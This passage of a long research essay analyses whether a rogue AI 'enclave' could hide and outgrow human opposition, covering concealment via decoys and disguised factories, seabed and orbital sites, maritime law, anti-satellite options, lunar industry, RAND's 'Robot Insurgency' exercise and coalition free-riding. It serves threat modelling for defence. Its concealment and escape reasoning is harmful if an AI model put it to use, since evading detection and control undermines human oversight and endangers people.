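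The median gap is two or three years, but the sample is biased because the table can't include plants that nobody has found. If five more plants had stayed secret for longer than Kangson, the median for all ten would be at least 16 years. South Africa shows that a plant can go undiscovered. In 1981 it finished a building near Pretoria for assembling nuclear bombs, and inspectors learned the building's purpose only after President F. W. de Klerk announced in 1993 that the country had made six bombs and dismantled them.

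Foreign intelligence agencies also already distrusted Iran, Syria and North Korea, and would probably give less attention to a company in a friendly country. But these plants were tiny by industrial standards. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges and needed at most a few megawatts, and none of the five plants had to mine its own ore, smelt its own metal and make its own machines on the same site. These cases are therefore better evidence about whether an enclave could hide its first workshop than about whether it could hide the full economy it would later need.

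### Decoys and the limits of sensors

AI might change the balance between hiding and finding. Many officers have expected more sensors and better software to make the battlefield transparent. In the RAND study that compared jets with drones, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) think decoys and carefully planned deception could favour the hider instead. They point out that no method is guaranteed to combine data from many sensors quickly.

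To see why, suppose that three sensors each detect ten objects and an analyst has to work out which detections belong together. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to match the detections from two sensors, and adding the third raises the number to about 13 trillion. Known methods find the best matching quickly for two sensors, but no known method is guaranteed to be quick in every case for three or more. A hider who understands the software can try to create the difficult cases, although an approximate answer is often good enough.

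A RAND commentary published by War on the Rocks in 2019 argued that deception might turn out to be AI's best military use. Edward Geist co-wrote both that commentary and the 2026 study, so the two are not independent.

This argument fits missile launchers much better than factories. A launcher moves, and an inflatable copy costs little. A convincing copy of a smelter would have to stay hot, receive trains of ore and draw power for years. A government looking for an industrial base can also spend months on the calculation and then send a drone or a spy to check, while a commander may have only minutes to hit a launcher before it drives away. Decoy factories could also make outsiders curious about a region they would otherwise have ignored.

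Decoys might help more after discovery. If an enclave had one real chip factory and nine imitations that looked the same from above, a coalition might have to attack all ten.

A full industrial base needs many sites, and each one adds to the risk of discovery. Suppose an enclave has 20 sites, and each has a 5% chance of being discovered each year, independently of the others. A single site would have an 86% chance of staying hidden for three years, but the chance of all 20 staying hidden that long would be less than 5%. Finding one site wouldn't necessarily expose the rest, but investigators could start tracing the trains, cables and orders that connect them.

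### A factory in plain view

An enclave can build in plain sight if it can hide what the buildings are for. Karnofsky, for example, imagines an AI headquarters that human allies own on paper. Teague and colleagues think a secret data centre would be easiest to disguise as an ordinary industrial building, because lorries and staff come and go there all the time.

Iraq did this on a larger scale in the late 1980s, when it built a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, that used huge electromagnets to enrich uranium. David Kay, who led inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, described the site in *Denial and Deception Practices of WMD Proliferators* (1995). The plant had no security fence, because it lay inside a large military zone, and no visible power supply, because an underground cable brought electricity from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away. Western intelligence knew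 the buildings existed, and American aircraft bombed them during the war, but outsiders understood their purpose only afterwards, with help from a defector.

Electricity use is similarly ambiguous. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do refrigerated warehouses and some chemical plants. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a data centre, even when it knows the building in detail, because the rental agreements are secret. Satellite images can't show whether the managers or the AI system make the decisions.

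But a false purpose has to be believable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a big AI company implausibly claiming to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. An enclave's accounts might also look strange, because an ordinary factory sells most of what it makes, while one growing as fast as possible would use its output to build more factories. Tax officials and bankers might wonder how the enclave paid its bills. It could sell enough to look normal, but it would then grow more slowly.

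A factory without workers might once have looked suspicious, but that will be weak evidence if automated factories become common. Inspectors would then have to establish who could give the machines orders and whether anybody could stop them. They would also need legal grounds to enter. After its enrichment plant at Natanz was revealed, Iran argued that its agreement with the IAEA required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. No comparable agreement requires a company to declare that its factories could run without people.

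### Discovery against doubling

Outsiders took two years to find Natanz, six to find al-Kibar and 16 to find Kangson. An enclave that doubled every year would be four times as large after two years, 64 times as large after six and about 65,000 times as large after 16. As calculated earlier, such an enclave, starting with 1/40,000 of the world's capital, would catch up with the outside world in about 16 years if the outside world grew at its present pace.

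The enclave could hardly hide its industrial buildup, because it would use so much electricity. The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts on average. If the enclave used as much electricity relative to its capital as the world does, it would start at about 90 megawatts, pass 1 gigawatt after three and a half years and reach 5 or 6 gigawatts after six. By the square-law calculation given earlier, an enclave with weapons nine times as good as the world's would need about 0.8% of world industry to hold off forces funded at the current level of world military spending. Reaching that size would take a 320-fold expansion over a little more than eight years, and the enclave would then use about 28 gigawatts, roughly as much electricity as Spain.

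A simple model shows how growth and discovery interact. Let *h* be the chance of discovery per year at the start, and suppose it rises in proportion to the enclave's size. If the enclave doubles every *d* years, its chance of still being hidden when it is *M* times its original size is

exp(−h × d × (M − 1) / ln 2)

The next table uses an invented starting value of 1% a year.

| Enclave doubles every | Still hidden at 8 times its first size | At 64 times | At 320 times |
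|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 40% | 1% |
| 6 months | 95% | 63% | 10% |
| 1 month | 99% | 93% | 68% |

If the enclave doubles in size every year, it has an even chance of being discovered within about five and a half years. Making it ten times harder to find at every size would add only about three and a third years, because the enclave would grow tenfold in that time. Faster growth helps more, since the enclave spends less time at each size where it is easy to notice.

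Whether fast growth helps an enclave stay hidden depends on what outsiders notice. If they mainly notice construction, fast growth gives no advantage, because the enclave has to do the same amount of building in less time. The evidence on data centres and submarine cables suggests that construction matters a great deal to detection. An enclave that doubled every month would also build as much each month as in its entire previous history, which would be difficult to pass off as ordinary business.

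An enclave would keep growing between its discovery and any attack. Israel bombed al-Kibar about six months after its agents reportedly got photographs of the site, and an enclave doubling every year would have grown by 41% in that time. Natanz was public knowledge for almost 23 years before anyone bombed it.

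## Remote, ocean and space sites: engineering and legal evidence

An enclave that couldn't hide for long might choose a place that was hard to reach. Attackers lose strength with distance, so a site in a desert, at sea or in space could give it some time. But the enclave would first have to get its own machines there, and it would still need deliveries of anything it couldn't make.

Five questions apply to every site: what supplies the energy, which raw materials are nearby, how the machines shed heat, how visible they are, and how quickly outsiders can get there.

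| Site | Energy | Raw materials | Cooling | Visibility | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Strong sunlight | Often good ores, little water | Hot air, large fans | High, under clear skies | Hours by aircraft |
| Polar land | Fuel or a reactor, no winter sun | Often under ice | Easy | Heat stands out against snow | Hours by aircraft, ships mostly in summer |
| Open sea | Wind, reactors, cables from land | Metals kilometres down | Easy | High on the surface, low on the seabed | Hours or days by ship |
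| Low Earth orbit | Nearly constant sunlight | None | Very large radiators | Very high | Minutes by missile |
| Moon | Sunlight, with two-week nights in most places | Metals, silicon, oxygen, little carbon | Very large radiators | High for telescopes and orbiters | About three days by rocket |

### Deserts and polar land

Deserts have plenty of solar energy. Solar panels producing an average of 1 gigawatt would cover only about 1/90,000 of the Sahara. Cooling is harder because there is little water. Removing 1 gigawatt of heat takes about 90,000 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 10 °C, compared with 24 cubic metres of water a second for the same warming.

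Mining companies have partly automated some remote sites. From Perth, Rio Tinto controls driverless trucks and trains at its iron mines about 1,500 kilometres away in the Pilbara, a hot, dry region of Western Australia. Mechanics still fly in to maintain the machines, and the ore goes by ship to steelworks overseas. The Pilbara is therefore good evidence that machines can dig and move ore in a remote place, but it provides little evidence that they could turn it into more machines there.

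Almost every desert also belongs to a state, which could send in its police. Bir Tawil, an area of about 2,000 square kilometres between Egypt and Sudan, is a rare exception because neither country claims it. But it has no coast, so everything the enclave imported would have to cross one of those countries by land or air.

Polar sites are easy to cool but hard to supply. Diamond mines in northern Canada have relied on an ice road that lasts about two months a year for most of their fuel and heavy equipment. When a warm winter cut the 2006 season short, the mines had to fly in fuel at great expense. A reactor could replace the fuel, and the US Navy ran a 1.8-megawatt one at McMurdo Station in Antarctica from 1962 to 1972. It broke down often, and McMurdo went back to diesel, which a tanker brings each summer behind an icebreaker. Building inside the ice has not worked well either. The US Army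 dug Camp Century, a base, into the Greenland ice sheet in 1959, but the moving ice squeezed the tunnels, and the army left within a decade.

Antarctica would not give an enclave legal shelter either. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty lets its leading members inspect any station at any time, and a 1991 protocol bans mining.

### Computers on the seabed

In 2018 Microsoft's Project Natick lowered a steel cylinder holding 855 servers to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. The cylinder drew up to 240 kilowatts from the local grid and stayed sealed for two years. Microsoft later said that six of the servers had failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land, so the failure rate underwater was about an eighth of the rate on land. It attributed the difference to the dry nitrogen inside the cylinder and the absence of people who might knock things loose. The counts are small, so the true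 ratio could be quite different. Microsoft has since stopped building underwater data centres.

The Chinese company Highlander and its partners put their first commercial data-centre module into the sea off Hainan in 2023. In 2025 they finished the first 2.3 megawatts of a site near Shanghai that uses power from an offshore wind farm, and they plan to expand the site to 24 megawatts. An enclave would need about 42 sites of that size to reach a gigawatt.

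These projects show that seawater can cool computers cheaply and that sealed servers can run for years without repairs, which would suit an enclave with few robots. Teague and colleagues found that a seabed site might also be hard to detect once it was running. But the servers came from factories on land, and an attacker who found the power cable could cut it. An attacker might also use sound. In 2024 computer scientists in Florida and Japan showed that loud sound from an underwater speaker could disrupt the hard drives of submerged servers from several metres away, although solid-state drives would avoid the problem.

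The sea also offers some raw materials, including seabed nodules that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In a 2022 trial in the Pacific, The Metals Company collected about 4,500 tonnes of them from more than four kilometres below the surface. The trial needed a large crewed ship, and a commercial operation would refine the nodules on land. Nobody has built a smelter or a chip factory on the open ocean, and a chip factory there would have to keep its machines still to within billionths of a metre.

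### What happened to settlements at sea

Several people have tried to escape governments by living on platforms at sea. Giorgio Rosa, an Italian engineer, built a 400-square-metre platform about 11 kilometres off Rimini, just outside what were then Italian waters. In 1968 he declared it independent as the Republic of Rose Island. Italian police occupied it within two months. In February 1969 the navy blew up its supports, and a storm destroyed what was left.

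Sealand has lasted much longer. In the 1960s Roy Bates, a former British army major, occupied an abandoned wartime gun platform about 12 kilometres off Suffolk. After his son fired warning shots at a passing vessel in 1968, an English court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, because the platform stood outside Britain's territorial waters, which then extended three miles. Armed men seized Sealand in 1978, and Bates recaptured it by helicopter without British help. In 1987 Britain extended its waters to 12 nautical miles, which put the platform inside them, but it still left the family alone.

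In 2000 a company called HavenCo opened a data centre on Sealand to host websites beyond the reach of any government. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, describes in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012) how the company attracted few customers and fell out with the Bates family. Its fuel and equipment came from land, and its customers and internet connections were subject to other countries' courts, so Britain had no need to storm the platform. Sealand probably survived because it did little harm, and governments would be less tolerant of an AI enclave.

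Thailand acted against a much smaller settlement in 2019. An American, Chad Elwartowski, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, had lived briefly in a floating cabin about six metres wide off Phuket. Its builders said it was outside Thailand's 12-mile territorial waters, but the Thai authorities accused the couple of threatening the country's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled, and the navy towed the cabin away.

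### What the law of the sea allows

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state's territorial waters extend up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. Within them, it can enforce its laws against a platform much as it would on land. The exclusive economic zone extends from there up to 200 miles from the coast. Other countries' ships can sail freely in this zone, but only the coastal state may build or authorize artificial islands. Thailand could therefore object to the cabin even if its builders had measured correctly. An artificial island has no territorial waters of its own, so an enclave could not create a legal buffer by building one.

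Beyond 200 miles, the convention gives states the freedom to build installations but doesn't extend it to private groups that answer to no state. No state can claim the high seas as its territory, and mining the deep seabed requires a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The United States has not joined the convention and issues its own mining permits. Most of this water is several kilometres deep, so the enclave would have to float.

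A warship may board a vessel on the high seas if it has good reason to think the vessel has no nationality. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea doesn't say what the warship may do next, and lawyers disagree about whether it can seize the vessel without a further legal basis. British courts have taken a broad view of the power to seize. In 1948 the Privy Council upheld the seizure of the *Asya*, a ship carrying Jewish migrants to Palestine, reasoning that no state had a right to complain on behalf of a ship without a flag. These rules less clearly cover a fixed platform, which may not count as a ship.

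An enclave could gain some legal protection by registering with a friendly country, because other states normally need the flag state's consent to board. But its safety would then depend on that country's government. Panama and Liberia, which register much of the world's shipping, agreed in 2004 to let the United States board their ships in search of weapons of mass destruction. Either could make a similar agreement about AI.

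### Orbital data centres in late 2026

Companies now have serious plans for computers in orbit. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, a constellation called Starmind. Each would be 70 to 75 metres long, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Only about 15,000 working satellites of any kind were in orbit that May, according to *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), an analysis for the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security. The analysis also lists plans for 88,000 satellites by the start-up Starcloud, 51,600 by Blue Origin and 2,800 by a Chinese group.

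The permit is evidence of SpaceX's ambition more than its progress. The company has until November 2033 to launch the first Starmind satellite and until 2040 to launch the last (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). In its IPO documents, quoted by Shi and Christensen, it warned investors about "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies".

The AI hardware flown so far is tiny. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its AI chips, which together have about as much computing power as one server. The satellite's solar arrays supply about 1 kilowatt, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, and Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that the chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to cool off. Larger hardware is on the way, and Jewett's (2026)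 *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* reports that Nvidia has worked with SpaceX to redesign its Vera Rubin computers for orbit.

Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that each megawatt of computing would need 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators, with a total mass of 34 to 59 tonnes. At that rate, a gigawatt system would weigh 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Launching it would take about 230 to 390 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket, each carrying 150 tonnes.

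Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects far less mass per gigawatt. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes his estimate that launching a million tonnes a year would add 100 gigawatts, which works out at 10,000 tonnes, or 67 flights, per gigawatt. When Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* appeared in May 2026, American regulators had approved at most 145 Starship launches a year. Forethought thinks those launches could carry about half a gigawatt a year.

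Starship isn't yet flying nearly that often. On its 14th flight it reached orbit and released 26 communications satellites, but an engine shutdown cut the mission from ten hours to three, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits Space Race Weekly*. On a later flight, the booster exploded, but SpaceX caught the returning upper stage at its launchpad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Forethought estimates that orbital data centres would cost the same as those on the ground if launch prices fell from about $1,500 per kilogram to about $100, which would require each Starship to fly roughly ten times. It doubts that orbital data centres will provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. An enclave might pay more than a business would for a safer site, but that would leave it less money for growth.

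Satellites in the right orbit get nearly constant sunlight, but they have no raw materials and are hard to repair. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips would fail each year, so 38% would be dead after five years. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a design that could make repairs easier by dividing each megawatt among 200 cartridges of 5 kilowatts, which robots might one day swap. Links between satellites are also slow by data-centre standards, and Forethought expects early systems to run existing models rather than train new ones. An enclave in orbit might therefore find it hard to improve its own AI.

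### The cooling sum

In a vacuum, a machine can get rid of heat only by radiating it. An ideal surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 K, or 27 °C, this comes to 459 watts, and a flat panel radiating from both sides sheds 918. One gigawatt therefore needs

1,000,000,000 / 918 ≈ 1,090,000 square metres

or about 1.1 square kilometres of panel.

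Real panels do worse, because they radiate imperfectly and absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. Forethought calculates that a panel at 20 °C would shed a net 633 watts per square metre, or 1.6 square kilometres per gigawatt. Its formula slightly understates the heat absorbed from the Earth, because paint that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, and correcting this adds about 8% to the area. Turyshev allows 2.5 square kilometres per gigawatt.

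Hotter radiators can be much smaller. At 350 K (77 °C), the ideal panel would need only 0.6 square kilometres, but it must be cooler than the chips to draw heat from them, and today's chips start to slow down at about 83 to 85 °C. Forethought estimates that a kilogram of modern radiator could shed 175 to 360 watts, compared with about 13 on the International Space Station. The radiators for a gigawatt would then weigh 2,800 to 5,700 tonnes instead of 77,000, though nobody has flown the lighter kind at this scale.

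A radiator this large would also be easy to see. An asteroid one kilometre wide, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, absorbs about 1 gigawatt of sunlight and gives it off as infrared. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, though it took decades. A gigawatt site in the inner solar system would be about as easy to spot. In low orbit, it would also pass over its enemies several times a day. The enclave could turn a flat radiator edge-on to the Earth, but that wouldn't hide it from telescopes elsewhere.

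### Shooting down satellites

Four countries have used missiles to destroy satellites of their own.

| Year | Country | Altitude of target | Pieces of debris tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | United States | 555 km | Nearly 300 |
| 2007 | China | About 865 km | Over 3,000 |
| 2008 | United States | About 250 km | Under 200 |
| 2019 | India | About 280 km | Over 100 |
| 2021 | Russia | About 480 km | Over 1,500 |

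The attackers knew each target's orbit in advance, and none of the targets maneuvered to avoid being hit. The record still shows that several states can hit a satellite in low orbit within minutes of firing, but not that they could destroy thousands. A gigawatt would take 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. Forethought estimates that each anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, which is more than it costs to replace a typical satellite. At $20 million each, 10,000 interceptors would cost $200 billion, and no country is known to have anything near that many.

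Debris would also endanger the attackers' own satellites. Some fragments from the Chinese test are still in orbit. A coalition would probably prefer weapons that leave no debris, such as jammers, high-powered microwaves, or spacecraft that approach a satellite and disable it. Forethought reports that Iranian jamming in 2026 blocked more than 80% of the data on some Starlink connections, until SpaceX cut the loss to about 10% in some areas. Jamming might be a serious problem for an enclave with its computers in orbit and its robots on the ground.

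A single nuclear explosion in space could disable many satellites. In 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, left a belt of radiation that over the following months ruined roughly a third of the satellites then in low orbit. Such a belt would damage the enclave's satellites and everyone else's alike.

Forethought thinks the defender of a large constellation probably has the advantage, because it can launch replacements in batches while the attacker has to deal with each satellite separately. This is reasonable for SpaceX or the United States, but an enclave without its own rockets could not launch replacements.

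Space law would also give the coalition somebody to hold responsible. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country must authorise and supervise its companies' activities in space, and the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it. The US government could order an American operator to shut down a constellation that AI systems had taken over, but the order would work only if the satellites still accepted the operator's commands.

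### Factories on the Moon

The Moon has raw materials, which orbit lacks. Its soil is rich in oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium, and some ridges near the poles are in sunlight most of the year. Carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen are scarce outside the cold polar craters, which is a problem for chipmaking because it uses large amounts of water and organic chemicals.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a NASA study from the summer of 1980, contains the best-known design for lunar industry. It proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would build a copy of itself in about a year. The factory would make 90 to 96% of its parts by mass from lunar soil and import the rest, including its electronics. The tonnage of imports would grow with the factory. After ten doublings, the factory would weigh 102,400 tonnes and would have imported about 4,100 tonnes if imports made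 up 4% of its mass, or more than 10,000 tonnes if they made up 10%.

Philip Metzger and colleagues were more optimistic in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013). They proposed starting with crude machines that could copy only part of themselves, then improving each generation until the industry needed nothing from Earth. In their model, delivering 12 tonnes over about 20 years would produce 156 tonnes of industrial equipment and 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes delivered, the industry could reach 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. But the model assumes that each generation can make the parts required of it, eventually including electronics, so it is better evidence about growth than about chipmaking. In a more cautious 2021 design, Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein estimated that a space probe might replicate about 70% of its mass, with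 its microchips brought from Earth.

Off-world production is still measured in grams. MOXIE, a device on NASA's Perseverance rover, made 122 grams of oxygen from the air of Mars between 2021 and 2023. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission took seven years to bring back about the same weight of rock and dust from the asteroid Bennu. More capable AI could speed up the design of lunar machines, but engineers would still have to find out how well the machines withstood abrasive dust and two-week nights.

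### Whether space could make a lead permanent

Tom Davidson gives another reason to go to space in the Forethought analysis of whether one country could outgrow the world. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country gets far ahead in technology and produces 90% of world output. If everyone stays on Earth, the leader will eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others will catch up. But if it claims 90% of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, the others will not have the resources to catch up.

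Davidson doubts that this would create a lead. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, and other countries would have good reason to compete if they foresaw that losing would leave them at its mercy. He thinks the split could be more unequal if the first to arrive could keep others out, but he leaves open whether that would happen.

By this reasoning, an enclave with 1% of world industry should expect about 1% of the solar system. That would make it enormously rich by present standards but no stronger relative to everyone else. It would get a larger share only if it arrived well before the others. A billionfold expansion takes 30 doublings, or 30 years at one a year, so rivals would have time to follow unless the enclave could stop them from launching. Governments that foresaw this might also act against the enclave while it was still on Earth.

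### Distance and dependence on chips

While a space enclave still needed deliveries, the coalition could defeat it by closing the launchpads. Forethought considers Starship the only rocket on course to launch at the cost and frequency required, and puts its competitors three to five years behind. An enclave that took over a rocket company might keep flying for a while, but its launchpads would be at known locations within missile range.

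An orbital enclave would then run down slowly. Besides the chip failures, Forethought expects the enclave's solar cells to lose 8% of their output each year. After ten years, 39% of its chips would still work and it would have 43% of its original power. The satellites might not last that long, because their thrusters are designed to last about five years and satellites in the lowest orbits would eventually fall back to Earth.

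Chips are light cargo. The silicon in one Nvidia H100 processor weighs about 1.5 grams. At the power consumption given earlier, a gigawatt would run about 770,000 of these processors, which together contain a little over a tonne of processor silicon. Memory, circuit boards and shielding would add much more weight, but a lunar enclave could still bring years of spare chips in a few landings. The spares would help it survive a blockade, but they would help less with growth, since ten doublings would take about a thousand times as many chips as it started with.

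Distance delays an attack much less than it delays independence. A rocket reaches the Moon in about three days, whereas Metzger and colleagues thought lunar industry would take some 20 years to stop needing supplies. The cost of getting there protects the enclave more than the travel time does. Astrobotic, an American company, has advertised delivery to the lunar surface at $1.2 million per kilogram, so landing 100 tonnes would cost $120 billion. Attackers would have to pay that price, but so would the enclave when it imported machines, until it could make everything, including chips, from lunar soil.

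An enclave would have to survive until then, and today's chip factories are all on Earth. If it built its own factories on Earth before leaving, it would face blockade and bombing while it was easiest to reach. It could instead leave early, but it would then depend for years on suppliers whose governments might block supply launches.

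## Exercises and past coalitions: would governments act together?

Governments would block an enclave's supply launches, blockade it or bomb it only if they agreed that it was a threat and were willing to pay for dealing with it. How many would have to agree depends on the method. One country with a strong air force could bomb a small enclave by itself, perhaps from a neighbour's bases, but an embargo would need nearly every country that makes the goods the enclave lacks.

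### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

The closest thing to a rehearsal is the exercise in *Infinite Potential*, which RAND published in October 2025. RAND staff ran the same scenario, "Robot Insurgency", four times over two months. Each run lasted about two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who acted as the Principals Committee while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Eleven of the officials took part in the last run.

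In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

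The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected culprit | What players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and forestalling Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Locking down networks quickly, across borders | Necessary partner |

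The players thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help. A wrong guess in the first week about who was to blame could therefore wreck the coalition needed in the second. The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening military network defences. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

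Players in every run doubted that the government could shut down the dangerous machines without shutting down everything else. Private companies owned the machines, and some had probably imported them, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate too. The players also wanted experts who could quickly analyse a captured AI system, and backups for services such as food, finance and health care. They had no agreed way to counterattack, and their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, players pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the communications needed to organise any response.

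All four groups said they would need international help, including China's, and wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before such a crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the confusion.

Four runs can't show how often real officials would respond this way. If only half of all such groups would ask for a back channel, four groups in a row would still do so one time in 16. The players were also not a random sample, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. Girven says in an article on the exercises that their goal is preparedness rather than prediction. The exercises are better at revealing missing plans and equipment, because even in a single run, experienced officials can notice that they have no way to do something.

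The exercise is weaker evidence about coalitions, because every player was on the American side. It shows that American experts would want China's help, but nobody played the Chinese leaders who would have to decide whether to give it. The scenario also had no territory to attack. The players never had to decide whether to bomb a factory complex in another country, or what to do about an enclave that had not yet hurt anyone.

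### Why coalitions fall short

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) explains why allies contribute too little to their common defence. If one ally defeats an enemy, the others are safer whether or not they helped. Each ally therefore contributes only as much as is worthwhile for itself, ignoring the benefit to the others. Large countries have the most to gain, so they tend to contribute a disproportionate share. In 1964, the United States spent about 9% of its output on defence, while its NATO ally Luxembourg spent less than 2%.

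A simple model shows how much effort this free riding could cost a coalition. Suppose country *i* gets a benefit of

vᵢ × ln(E)

from a total effort *E* against the enclave, where vᵢ is the size of its stake, and each unit of effort costs one unit. An extra unit brings the country a benefit of vᵢ/E, so it stops contributing once *E* reaches vᵢ. The country with the largest stake goes on longest, and by then nobody else has a reason to add anything. Total effort therefore equals the largest single stake, while the best total for the coalition as a whole would be the sum of all the stakes.

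If each country's stake is proportional to its output and the largest country has 25% of the coalition's output, the coalition makes only a quarter of the effort that would be best for it as a whole. For example, if it ought to commit 40% of the outside world's industry, it would commit 10%. An enclave with weapons nine times as good would then need about 3% of world industry to hold out, instead of about 12%, by the earlier square-law calculation. If the enclave doubled in size every year, it would reach 3% nearly two years before it reached 12%.

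The model overpredicts free riding, since small allies do contribute something and large ones can pressure them. Free riding also matters much less while the enclave is small. A country that can remove the threat by itself with little effort may do so even if others benefit without contributing, as Israel did when it bombed al-Kibar.

Countries may also wait too long. Political scientists have often argued that states combine against a power that threatens to dominate them. Randall Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2006) examines cases in which they responded weakly or late, and attributes this to domestic politics. Leaders may disagree about whether a threat is serious or how to meet it, and a weak government may not dare to ask a divided public for sacrifices. German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936 in breach of two treaties, but Britain and France didn't declare war on Germany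 until September 1939. An enclave that doubled every year would grow 11-fold in that time. Britain and France used some of those years to rearm, but Germany was rearming too.

This was not unique to the 1930s. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues examined eight international systems covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. In ancient China, the kingdom of Qin had conquered all its main rivals by 221 BC, partly by bribing their officials and breaking up their alliances. An enclave with something valuable to sell could try the same tactics.

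Trade gives countries another reason to stay out of a coalition. The Soviet Union sold Germany oil and grain until the day Germany invaded it in 1941. Rhodesia's neighbours kept it supplied for years. In 2015, the year after Russia seized Crimea, several European energy companies agreed to take part in a new gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. An AI enclave might offer its customers cheap medicines, robots or software that nobody else could make.

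A country that feared the enclave might still reasonably refuse to join a coalition against it. Suppose joining an embargo would cost the country $10 billion in lost trade and raise the embargo's chance of success by one percentage point. Joining is worthwhile only if the country values success at more than $1 trillion. A small country whose participation made no difference would lose the trade and gain nothing, unless other members paid it to join or threatened it for staying out.

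### The case for unity

An AI enclave might still be easier to unite against than most past enemies. It would have no diaspora, fellow believers or treaty allies, unless its human sponsors brought some with them. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states respond to threats rather than to power alone, judging a threat by a state's total power, nearness, offensive weapons and apparent intentions. Most countries would be far from the enclave's factories, but if the AI system could attack through the internet, distance would not protect them from those attacks.

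*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that a rogue AI system could threaten the United States as seriously as a hostile state could, and might be impossible to deter. It also points out that even rival powers cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly drafted much of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War.

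One weakness of that precedent is that both countries already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop others from getting them, while India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty. The countries that led in AI would likewise have the clearest interest in destroying an enclave. Poorer countries might see an enclave as a way to avoid depending on those countries, as Agent-4's hosts do in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

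Unity also depends on how the enclave behaves. Britain and the Soviet Union had distrusted each other for more than 20 years, but within three weeks of Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, they signed an agreement to fight together. An enclave that attacked several great powers at once could expect a similar reaction. If it instead paid its bills and harmed nobody, governments would argue about what it might do later.

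### The coalition against the Islamic State

Almost every government wanted to destroy the Islamic State, a jihadist group that held breakaway territory in Iraq and Syria. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and declared a caliphate. At its height it ruled roughly 8 million people and 110,000 square kilometres. American aircraft began bombing it on 8 August, two months after Mosul fell. By early December, about 60 governments and organisations had joined the American-led coalition, and by early 2019 the coalition had 79 members.

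The coalition's members contributed very unequally. The United States carried out most of the more than 34,000 air strikes, while many others provided training, money or only nominal support. Iraqi troops and Kurdish-led forces did most of the ground fighting. The Syrian Democratic Forces, a mainly Kurdish-led alliance, said they lost about 11,000 fighters. Recapturing Mosul alone took nine months. Islamic State lost its last village on 23 March 2019, nearly five years after declaring its caliphate. An enclave that doubled every year would have grown about 26-fold in that time.

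Having a common enemy didn't end the rivalries among those fighting the Islamic State. Russia and Iran fought it outside the coalition and supported the Syrian government, which many coalition members opposed. Turkey was a member but regarded the coalition's main Kurdish partners in Syria as terrorists. When Turkey attacked the Kurdish-held district of Afrin in January 2018, many Kurdish fighters left the front against the Islamic State to defend Afrin.

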